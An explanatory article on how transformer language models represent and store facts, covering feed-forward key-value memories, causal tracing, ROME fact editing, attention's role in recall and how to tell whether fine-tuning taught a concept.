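# Where Transformers Store Concepts, and How to Tell Whether Fine-Tuning Has Taught One

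## What it means for a model to store and to learn a concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks of arithmetic. Training on a very large collection of writing sets the numbers inside those blocks. People often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection, to teach it a house style, how to follow instructions, or information that the first collection left out.

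A fine-tuned model can talk fluently about a subject it never mentioned before, whether the training stored new knowledge or only changed how the model answers. The difference matters when someone asks a question that the training texts do not cover. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the parts of a transformer, because fine-tuning works only by changing those parts.

### One sentence through a transformer

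A model given the text "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called the token's input embedding. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so the vector for "Bridge" contains no information yet about San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the input embedding to a basic definition without context, which is enough to guess that "pie" may follow "apple".

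The input embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (many papers write MLP or FFN), and each of them reads the running vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, block $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a_\ell$ the attention layer's addition and $f_\ell$ the feed-forward layer's. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between positions. Whatever a weight matrix deep in the model holds, it can affect the answer only through what it adds there.

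The attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. At the position of "Bridge", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at this position and each earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value vector the head adds to the stream at "Bridge". This adds information about "Golden" and "Gate" to the stream at "Bridge", which until then did not indicate which bridge was meant.

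The feed-forward layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to make it longer, applies a function that suppresses weak values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original length. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, with invented figures, a strong "Golden Gate Bridge" signal leads the layer to add 0.9 times a "San Francisco" direction, 1.0 times a "completed in 1937" direction and 0.8 times a "designed by Joseph Strauss" direction. Experiments support the view that feed-forward layers store facts, though some researchers dispute it.

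Later attention layers can carry "San Francisco" on to the last position, that of "in". After the final block the model compares the running vector there with the output embedding of every token in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot h_L)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h_L)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the output embedding of token $t$ and $h_L$ is the final vector. If the model has worked as intended, "San" gets a high probability. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the table of output embeddings by its common name, the "unembedding matrix". Some models have tied embeddings, using one matrix for both input and output, so changing a token's input embedding also changes how readily the model produces that token.

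### Weights and activations

The embedding tables, the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices are weights. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every text. The running vectors and attention scores are activations, which the model computes again for each text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) says that activations represent information, while weights read it, transform it and write the result back.

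So asking where a model represents something is a question about its activations on a particular text, while asking where it stores something is a question about its weights. A model can represent a claim without storing it. Suppose a prompt says that in a certain novel the Golden Gate Bridge stands in Lisbon. The model can answer questions about the novel correctly, and while it does, its activations must represent that claim somehow, even though its weights have not changed.

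Othello-GPT is a cleaner case. Researchers trained this small model only on move lists from the board game Othello. Others then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, and recovered the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly. When they altered the activations to erase a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the model updates its internal representation of the board during play. Its weights store a way of working out the current position rather than the position itself.

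In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same gap with facts. They put false claims in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt, without training the model on them, and applied a probe they had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probe tended to classify the claims as true, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Such a result is evidence about representation but provides little evidence about storage.

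Storage is the harder question. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that activation-based methods have revealed much about intermediate representations but rather little about how the weights compute with them. Their method splits the weights into simple parts, and they demonstrated it on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Cao and colleagues have since applied a related method to single weight matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters. A concept is also unlikely to be found in a single neuron, because models seem to represent many more features in a layer than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

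### Facts, concepts and behaviours

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Golden Gate Bridge, is located in, San Francisco). A concept is a category or property that can appear in many facts, such as "bridge" or "below sea level". A behaviour is a regular way of responding, such as refusing certain requests or answering in two sentences. Bau Lab's course notes *Are Concepts Different from Words?* describe concepts inside a model as invariants, structures that keep their role when the language or phrasing changes.

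Beckmann and Queloz distinguish having a concept from connecting facts. For them, a concept can be of an individual thing as well as a category. Their main example is a direction that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model of undisclosed size. The direction became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore helped produce the output and was not merely correlated with it.

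That the bridge is in San Francisco is a separate fact, which links two concepts and is true because of how the world happens to be. Other links, like the one from "cat" to "mammal", belong to the concept itself, although philosophers disagree about how sharp this distinction is. One correct sentence after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a new concept, because the model could have learned the sentence by linking concepts it already had or by memorizing a string of words.

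Their account has a third tier, the grasp of a principle that unifies many facts. The standard example is a one-layer transformer that researchers trained on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The model soon got every training example right but still failed on sums it had not seen. It became nearly perfect on those only after about 10,000 passes through the data, using a general method that the researchers could find in its weights. Its answers on the training examples were perfect both when it had memorised them and later when it used a rule, so those answers alone did not show which it was doing.

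### Fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, called the base model. Over many training texts, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with the tokens that actually follow and adjusts each weight slightly to make those tokens more probable. It favors any change that raises those probabilities, whether the change stores a fact, a turn of phrase or a habit of tone. Unless training is restricted to certain weights, every weight in the model can change.

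Freezing is one such restriction, in which the experimenter holds chosen weights at their old values and trains the rest. If a model learns a new fact with its embeddings frozen, then learning that fact did not require changing the embeddings, though an unrestricted run might still have changed them. A frozen layer's output can still change, because changes in earlier layers alter its input. In a model with tied embeddings, freezing the input embeddings also freezes the output embeddings, because they are the same matrix.

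LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrices fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, that makes about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. The saving in memory is the main reason people use it. The limit is that the addition can write into the layer's output along at most $r$ directions. It's tempting to infer that LoRA can teach only shallow things, but the documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B often produced beliefs that held up in reasoning and debate, and they trained with LoRA.

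### Four explanations of a changed answer

Suppose someone has a language model write thousands of news reports, textbook passages and gazetteer entries about Dunmarrow, a fictional harbour city. The documents all assume that the city lies three metres below sea level and stays dry because pumps run day and night. After fine-tuning on these documents, a model describes Dunmarrow readily, and at least four things could explain why.

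It may be format learning, a change in how the model answers with no change in the facts it stores. In that case, the model has learned the brisk style of a gazetteer and now gives every city an exact elevation, even though the one for Dunmarrow is a guess. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) created an artificial version of this situation. Every fact had already occurred in the original training and fine-tuning only introduced a new way of asking, so the model only had to learn to treat the new prompt like the old one.

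The change may be redirection, in which training makes the model use, or stop using, an ability or concept it already had. The base model's training data included plenty about dikes and flooding. Fine-tuning could simply make the model mention these for any unfamiliar city, without storing the fact that Dunmarrow in particular is low-lying. Redirection can also remove a block. Bau Lab's notes describe DeepSeek models that encode politically sensitive topics internally but refuse to discuss them. Training that removed the refusal would look like new knowledge to someone who saw only the models' answers.

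An isolated association is a newly stored link that the model recalls only under prompts close to the training data. For example, the weights now connect "Dunmarrow" and a question about height with "three metres below sea level", and with nothing else. When a model has integrated a concept, it can also draw inferences from what it has stored, apply it in new contexts, and keep using it when challenged.

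Asking a question that resembles none of the documents helps to separate these. One example is what a week-long power cut in a wet winter would do to the city's streets. For most cities the natural answer is that the street lamps and traffic signals would go out, but in Dunmarrow the pumps would also stop and the streets would flood.

| Explanation | "How high does Dunmarrow lie?" | Power cut in Dunmarrow | Power cut in an invented city absent from the training data |
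|---|---|---|---|
| Format learning | An exact figure, probably wrong | Lamps and signals, in gazetteer prose | Lamps and signals, in gazetteer prose |
| Redirection | Somewhere low, perhaps right by luck | Flooding | Flooding |
| Isolated association | Three metres below sea level | Lamps and signals | Lamps and signals |
| Integrated concept | Three metres below sea level | Flooding, because the pumps stop | Lamps and signals |

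A model that uses redirection still answers the hard question correctly. Only the comparison with a city that the model never read about shows that it is using redirection, so without such a control, an unusual question can be as misleading as an easy one.

An experiment has shown the contrast between the last two rows. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, which the model saw only as code numbers, and then fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities placed in the Atlantic. When the fine-tuning examples were about distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances, but when the same model was fine-tuned on angles between the same cities, it could use them in the other tasks too. It is unknown how often this happens in large models that learn from ordinary prose, and Park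 does not claim to have found the mechanism.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of genuine learning that could be used to decide which rows count. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as knowing something if it fills in the missing item correctly. On the elevation question, an isolated association passes that test as well as an integrated concept does. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) restates five philosophical definitions for language models. One of them requires the belief to be true, so no model could know anything about Dunmarrow's height, however well it reasoned from that height. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) says the debate has lacked a clear definition and proposes one based on answering every question within some scope, but notes that most scopes are far too large to check in full.

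The four explanations are working categories, and they can mix. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, would object to separating format from knowledge at all. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose size Google has not published, to write in ten tones, and a second model matched 96.3% of the responses to the right tone. After fine-tuning on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, Gemini answered 11% of exam questions correctly. These results are not a fair comparison of style and facts, because the tone runs had much less to teach and used the same kind of conversation for training and testing, while the other runs went from articles to exam questions. Over roughly 4,000 further runs, it made little difference whether the information concerned a real thing or a persona for the model to adopt. *From Style to Facts* also points out that small steps lead from writing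 in British English to acting as if England had won a World Cup. This is a good argument against treating style and facts as two kinds of training, but a weaker one against the table above, where the explanations still predict different answers.

A single answer can also come from a mix of mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes all sports, while another responds to the name and promotes basketball. A model's mention of a flood in Dunmarrow could likewise come partly from a general tendency to mention floods and partly from a stored fact about the city. A model may also accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could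 identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law.

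## How facts are traced to feed-forward layers

Most attempts to find where a transformer stores facts point to its feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical model. Researchers have examined these weights directly, and have also interfered with models while they recalled a fact to see which layers the answer depends on. The facts they traced came from the models' original training. Facts learned through fine-tuning may follow a different path through the model, which a later section covers.

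### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe a feed-forward layer as a memory. In their account the first matrix is a list of keys $k_i$, and the second is a list of values $v_i$, one for each key. Leaving out constant terms, the layer turns the running vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(x \cdot k_i)$$

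where $\phi$ is the function that suppresses weak values. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, one key would match the vector for the bridge's full name, and its value would point towards "San Francisco". These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual number of pairs in a layer as four times the length of the running vector. Researchers often call each pair a neuron.

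To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that gave it the highest coefficient, and a graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. Every key had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. In layers 1 to 9, these were mostly surface patterns, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more were topics, such as television shows. Only one student judged each key, but an automated test on 1,600 keys supported the findings. Removing the last word of a passage changed the coefficient less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

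The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings to find the next token it ranked highest, then compared this with the actual next token in the passage that most strongly activated the value's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times better than chance, but most values remained unexplained. A single passage also activated hundreds of key-value pairs per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token in the layer's combined output was not the top token for any individual value.

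Feed-forward layers detect patterns and help predict what follows, but this doesn't show that they store facts. A key that responds to television shows might play no part in recalling who starred in one.

### Causal tracing

A more direct test is to damage the model's information about a subject and see which internal activation, when restored, brings back the right answer. This is a form of activation patching, replacing an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call their version causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

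1. In the clean run, they give the model the prompt and save all of its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and let the model continue as usual. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its saved clean value. Everything after that point then runs without further interference.

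The indirect effect of that activation is the amount of probability the correct answer regains:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, measured as the probability in the clean run minus the probability in the noised run.

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) already completed correctly. The correct answer's average probability fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring the running vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. As expected, they also found strong effects at the prompt's last token in the final layers, because the model computes its prediction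 from there.

They then separated the feed-forward layers from the attention layers. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They had to restore ten neighbouring layers together because restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so the result can only narrow the effect to a band of layers.

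In a further test, they restored the clean running vector at the subject's last token but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in a low layer then had very little effect, while restoring it in a higher layer still worked. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. These results suggest that the low-layer vector identifies the subject, but the model needs the middle feed-forward layers to turn that into the answer.

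From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that when the model reaches the last token of the subject, the middle feed-forward layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add its memorised properties. Attention in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

Some individual cases differ from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token of the name. When GPT-2 XL correctly completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the answer depended mostly on "Madame", so the model seems to have guessed from the French title rather than recalled a fact about her. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the model has stored the fact, even in a sample that the researchers had filtered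 for facts the model knew. The method also needs heavy noise, because with a third as much, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became too small to analyse. The general pattern held in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, though the peak moved to different layers.

### Rewriting one fact

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can show that an answer depends on what the middle feed-forward layers produce, but not that their weights contain the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change a single fact by changing one weight matrix, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

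ROME edits the second matrix $W$ of one middle feed-forward layer. Here "key" no longer has its earlier meaning and refers to the whole list of coefficients $m$ that the first half of the layer computes for a subject. The value is the layer's whole output. A fact in this sense can involve many neurons.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. The derivation assumes that training has made $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible in the least-squares sense, which implies

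$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The editor wants a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns the value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise keeps $\hat W K$ as close to $V$ as it can. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Introducing a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves

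$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then determines the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The matrix that ROME adds is one column times one row, the same form as a LoRA addition with $r = 1$. ROME computes it in one step, without training, once it has $C$, $k_*$ and $v_*$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. They got $k_*$ by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the coefficients at its last token. For $v_*$, they searched for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, penalizing vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

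A case with two-number vectors shows what the edit does. Suppose the first output number counts in favour of Seattle and the second in favour of Paris, and the Space Needle has the key $(1, 0)$. The layer starts with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so its output for the Space Needle is $(2, 0)$, which means Seattle. To move the tower to Paris, the editor asks for $(0, 2)$. With $C$ set to the identity matrix for simplicity, $\Lambda$ is $(0,2) - (2,0) = (-2, 2)$, and

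$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Another Seattle landmark in this example has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Before the edit, its output was $(1.2, 0.8)$, which favours Seattle. After the edit, its output is $(0, 2)$, which favours Paris, so the edit has changed this landmark's location too. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$, which has no overlap with the Space Needle's key, keeps its old output.

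For any other key $q$, the output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} q}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction, 0.6 in the example, measures how much the two keys overlap, and the side effect is proportional to it. The matrix $C$ adjusts the measure for directions that many keys share. If the two numbers in a key tended to rise together, so that $C$ had 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the fraction for the second landmark would fall to 0.2. But the key $(0, 1)$ would get a fraction of −0.5, so its output would change as well. This correction reduces the total damage but can increase the damage to some facts.

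Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, checking whether the false answer became more probable than the true one. They repeated the check with rephrased prompts, and also tested neighbouring subjects, for which the true answer should remain more probable. They compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, a variant that limits how much each weight can change, and an editing method based on "knowledge neurons".

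The knowledge-neuron idea comes from Dai and colleagues (2022), who looked for facts in individual neurons. As Meng and colleagues describe it, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, then edits the fact by adding scaled embedding vectors to the matching rows of the feed-forward matrix. Dai and colleagues demonstrated it on BERT, an older model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

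| GPT-2 XL, percentage of tests passed | New answer wins | New answer wins when rephrased | Neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. Ordinary fine-tuning did even more damage on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, where only 10.3% of the neighbour tests still passed, compared with 78.9% for ROME. The knowledge-neuron edits hardly changed GPT-2 XL. This is stronger evidence against the editing method than against the idea that particular neurons matter, since the method could have found relevant neurons but changed them badly.

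ROME edits also worked best at the subject's last token. Edits at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis, although later researchers dispute that a successful edit shows where a fact was stored.

Even a successful edit has limited reach. The association is stored in one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's landmark. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text describing him as known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than the exact sentence, but the model had made up the added detail.

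### The part attention plays in recall

The tracing results do not show how the model picks one property from everything it has stored about a subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) followed the whole process in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and in GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

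In their account, the model recalls the fact in three steps. First, the early feed-forward layers add many properties of the company to the running vector at the last token of "Beats Music". Second, information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right property from the company's vector.

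For the first step, Geva and colleagues compared the running vector with the output embeddings and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For Iron Man, the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The average of the subject's input embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related tokens come from the layers after the input embeddings. The researchers then set the feed-forward or the attention outputs to zero for ten layers at a time, and concluded that the early feed-forward layers are the main source.

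They studied the other steps by preventing the last token from attending to chosen positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the relation's tokens cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens cut it by up to 60%. This second effect occurred in higher layers than the first, whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

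Attention carried out the extraction in about 70% of the predictions studied, and the heads involved often had links between subjects and properties in their own weights. This complicates the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues that attention mostly copies what the feed-forward layers have produced, since some factual knowledge may also be in the attention weights. A vector that favours fifty related words also contains a good deal of loose association along with any facts.

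All of this evidence came from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models, and on DeepSeek models derived from LLaMA and Qwen. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and each was tested on 100 facts. GPT and LLaMA mostly showed the same pattern. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token also had a large effect.

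Their other tests gave conflicting evidence about what this means. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, holding the most influential feed-forward layers at their corrupted values removed 84% of the restoration effect, while doing the same with attention removed only 8%. Choe and colleagues argue that this test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. When they set the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers to zero, the Qwen-based models lost many of the words related to the subject.

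Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers. A simpler possibility is that the model needs early attention to join the parts of a name, and without it the feed-forward layers never receive a vector for the right subject. Meng and colleagues had already suggested something similar for the larger GPT-style models, where the first attention layers also mattered more than in GPT-2. Choe and colleagues have not established the cause, and their results vary even within the LLaMA family, where the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 depended on early attention as Qwen did.

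### How many facts a layer can hold

If each neuron stored one fact, each feed-forward layer in the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020 could hold only 4,096 facts. Each neuron in that model has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, so a fact would take up 2,048 weights, although picking one answer out of 4,096 takes only 12 bits of information.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical minimum for the number of weights a layer needs to store facts. Suppose a layer must be able to store any assignment of answers to $F$ questions, each with $A$ possible answers. There are $A^F$ such assignments, so the layer needs at least $F \log_2 A$ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as $F \log A$. A million facts with 1,024 possible answers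 each would need at least ten million bits, or five million weights at two bits per weight.

According to Dugan and colleagues, trained language models approached this limit in earlier experiments, in the sense that the number of facts they stored grew at the best possible rate. Those experiments often used artificial facts, which are easier to count. Any explanation of this result has to allow many facts to share the same weights without too much confusion between them.

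Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, offer such a model. Their starting point is an old kind of memory, the Hebbian memory, which stores facts by adding up one small matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$$

Looking up the key $k_i$ returns $v_i$ multiplied by the squared length of $k_i$, plus every other value $v_t$ multiplied by the overlap $k_t \cdot k_i$. These unwanted additions, called cross-talk, have the same source as the side effect of a ROME edit. Garcia and colleagues construct a feed-forward layer that approximately squares each overlap. For the two landmarks above, the overlap would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, and smaller overlaps shrink even more, so the layer can store more facts before they interfere. They prove that when the keys and values point in evenly spread directions, the number of facts such a layer can store grows in proportion to $W / \log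 W$, where $W$ now stands for the number of weights. This matches the theoretical limit when the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts.

A feed-forward layer can store a fact that the transformer cannot reliably use. Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the layer scores the right answer above every other answer, by any margin. But attention mixes other tokens into the key that the layer receives, and the resulting error can erase a small margin. They showed this by training a feed-forward layer on a table of facts and placing it in a small transformer, where each key appeared among meaningless tokens. The transformer answered reliably only after the margins had grown larger than was needed to store the whole table. Dugan and colleagues had likewise found that a layer loses some usability when it stores more facts.

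The researchers set the weights by formula or trained them on artificial tables, and their transformers had only one block. The results show that a feed-forward layer can store facts this efficiently with overlapping keys, which is a reason to doubt that each fact has its own neuron. They do not show that a language model trained on ordinary text stores facts this way.

### Specialised neurons and gradual concepts

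Facts can share neurons and still be concentrated in some neurons more than others. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how specialised neurons are for particular subjects in 20 open models. They chose 525 people, places, events and similar subjects from Wikipedia and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each. For each subject, they found the neurons whose coefficients differed most between questions about that subject and questions about others. They then switched off between 10% and 50% of the neurons in every layer after the fifth, starting with those that differed most. A model counts as specialised if it then fails the questions about that subject but still answers the others.

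Models with more knowledge were more specialised, with a correlation of 0.92. In the Qwen1.5 family, the specialisation score rose from 0.019 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion. Scores were also higher for subjects with more Wikipedia readers. The developers of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, published copies from different stages of training. In these copies, specialisation stayed low until well after the model had begun to answer questions correctly. Switching off between 5% and 20% of the neurons gave the clearest separation, which is still a very large number of neurons for one subject.

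Hong and colleagues used the same questions to choose the neurons and to measure the damage, so some of the specialisation may be to those particular questions. To show that specialisation improves knowledge, they also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on texts about ten well-known subjects. LLaMA 2's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 when they trained only the most active neurons and to 0.63 when they trained all the feed-forward neurons, but fell to 0.58 when they trained a random selection. The reported spreads of 0.1 to 0.3 are larger than these differences, so the claim that specialisation improves knowledge needs more evidence.

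General concepts such as negation or cause and effect seem to take shape over many layers. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) studied seven of them in 35 models. For each concept, Henry gave the model contrasting texts, such as texts with positive and negative sentiment, and measured how far apart the two groups of running vectors were at every layer, relative to the spread within each group. This separation often peaked at more than one layer, and each concept had an average of 2.2 regions per model. In Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the separation for the order of events in time peaked at layers 4 and 12. For causation in GPT-2 XL, a single region covered all 48 layers.

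Henry is an independent researcher, and the second version of the paper withdraws some claims from the first. The method divides the model's entire depth into regions, so finding a region at a given layer means little without its score. More importantly, the method measures how easily two kinds of text can be distinguished by their activations, so it provides evidence about representation, not storage. Henry predicted that interventions would work best in the middle of a region, but the experiments did not support this. In models that represent a concept redundantly, interventions worked best after the region ended.

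## What a successful edit shows about location

Meng and colleagues changed one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 XL, and the model began to give the false answer they had chosen. Later experiments have given good reasons to doubt that such an edit shows where the model had stored the true answer. Many claims about location depend on this inference, in which a researcher changes some weights, sees the answer change, and concludes that those weights held the fact.

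### Editing facts away from where tracing finds them

If the inference is sound, an edit should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this fact by fact in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They traced 652 facts that the model completed correctly. ROME usually edits layer 6 of this model, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

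They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact, trying nine different layers one at a time. They scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it. The average was 0.99 at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers there was almost no relationship.

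Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict edit scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%, so adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained only 0.1 percentage points more.

Because ROME succeeded almost everywhere, most of this variation probably came from its failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. This objection is weaker for the scores on rephrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and tracing still added just 2.4 points.

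Writing in a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems, each with four methods: ROME, its successor MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, and two versions of fine-tuning, which make limited changes to either one layer or five. One prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the right answer is "Spain".

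| Editing problem | What the edit has to do | Most that tracing added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

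Fact forcing is the problem most like causal tracing, because both require the model to reach the right answer from a noised subject. Even there, the choice of edited layer explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 66.6%.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing predicted ROME's success no better for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that most facts are spread so widely that an edit to any layer changes part of them. The researchers got similar results with GPT-2 XL, and also when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. All the facts were simple and given in short English prompts.

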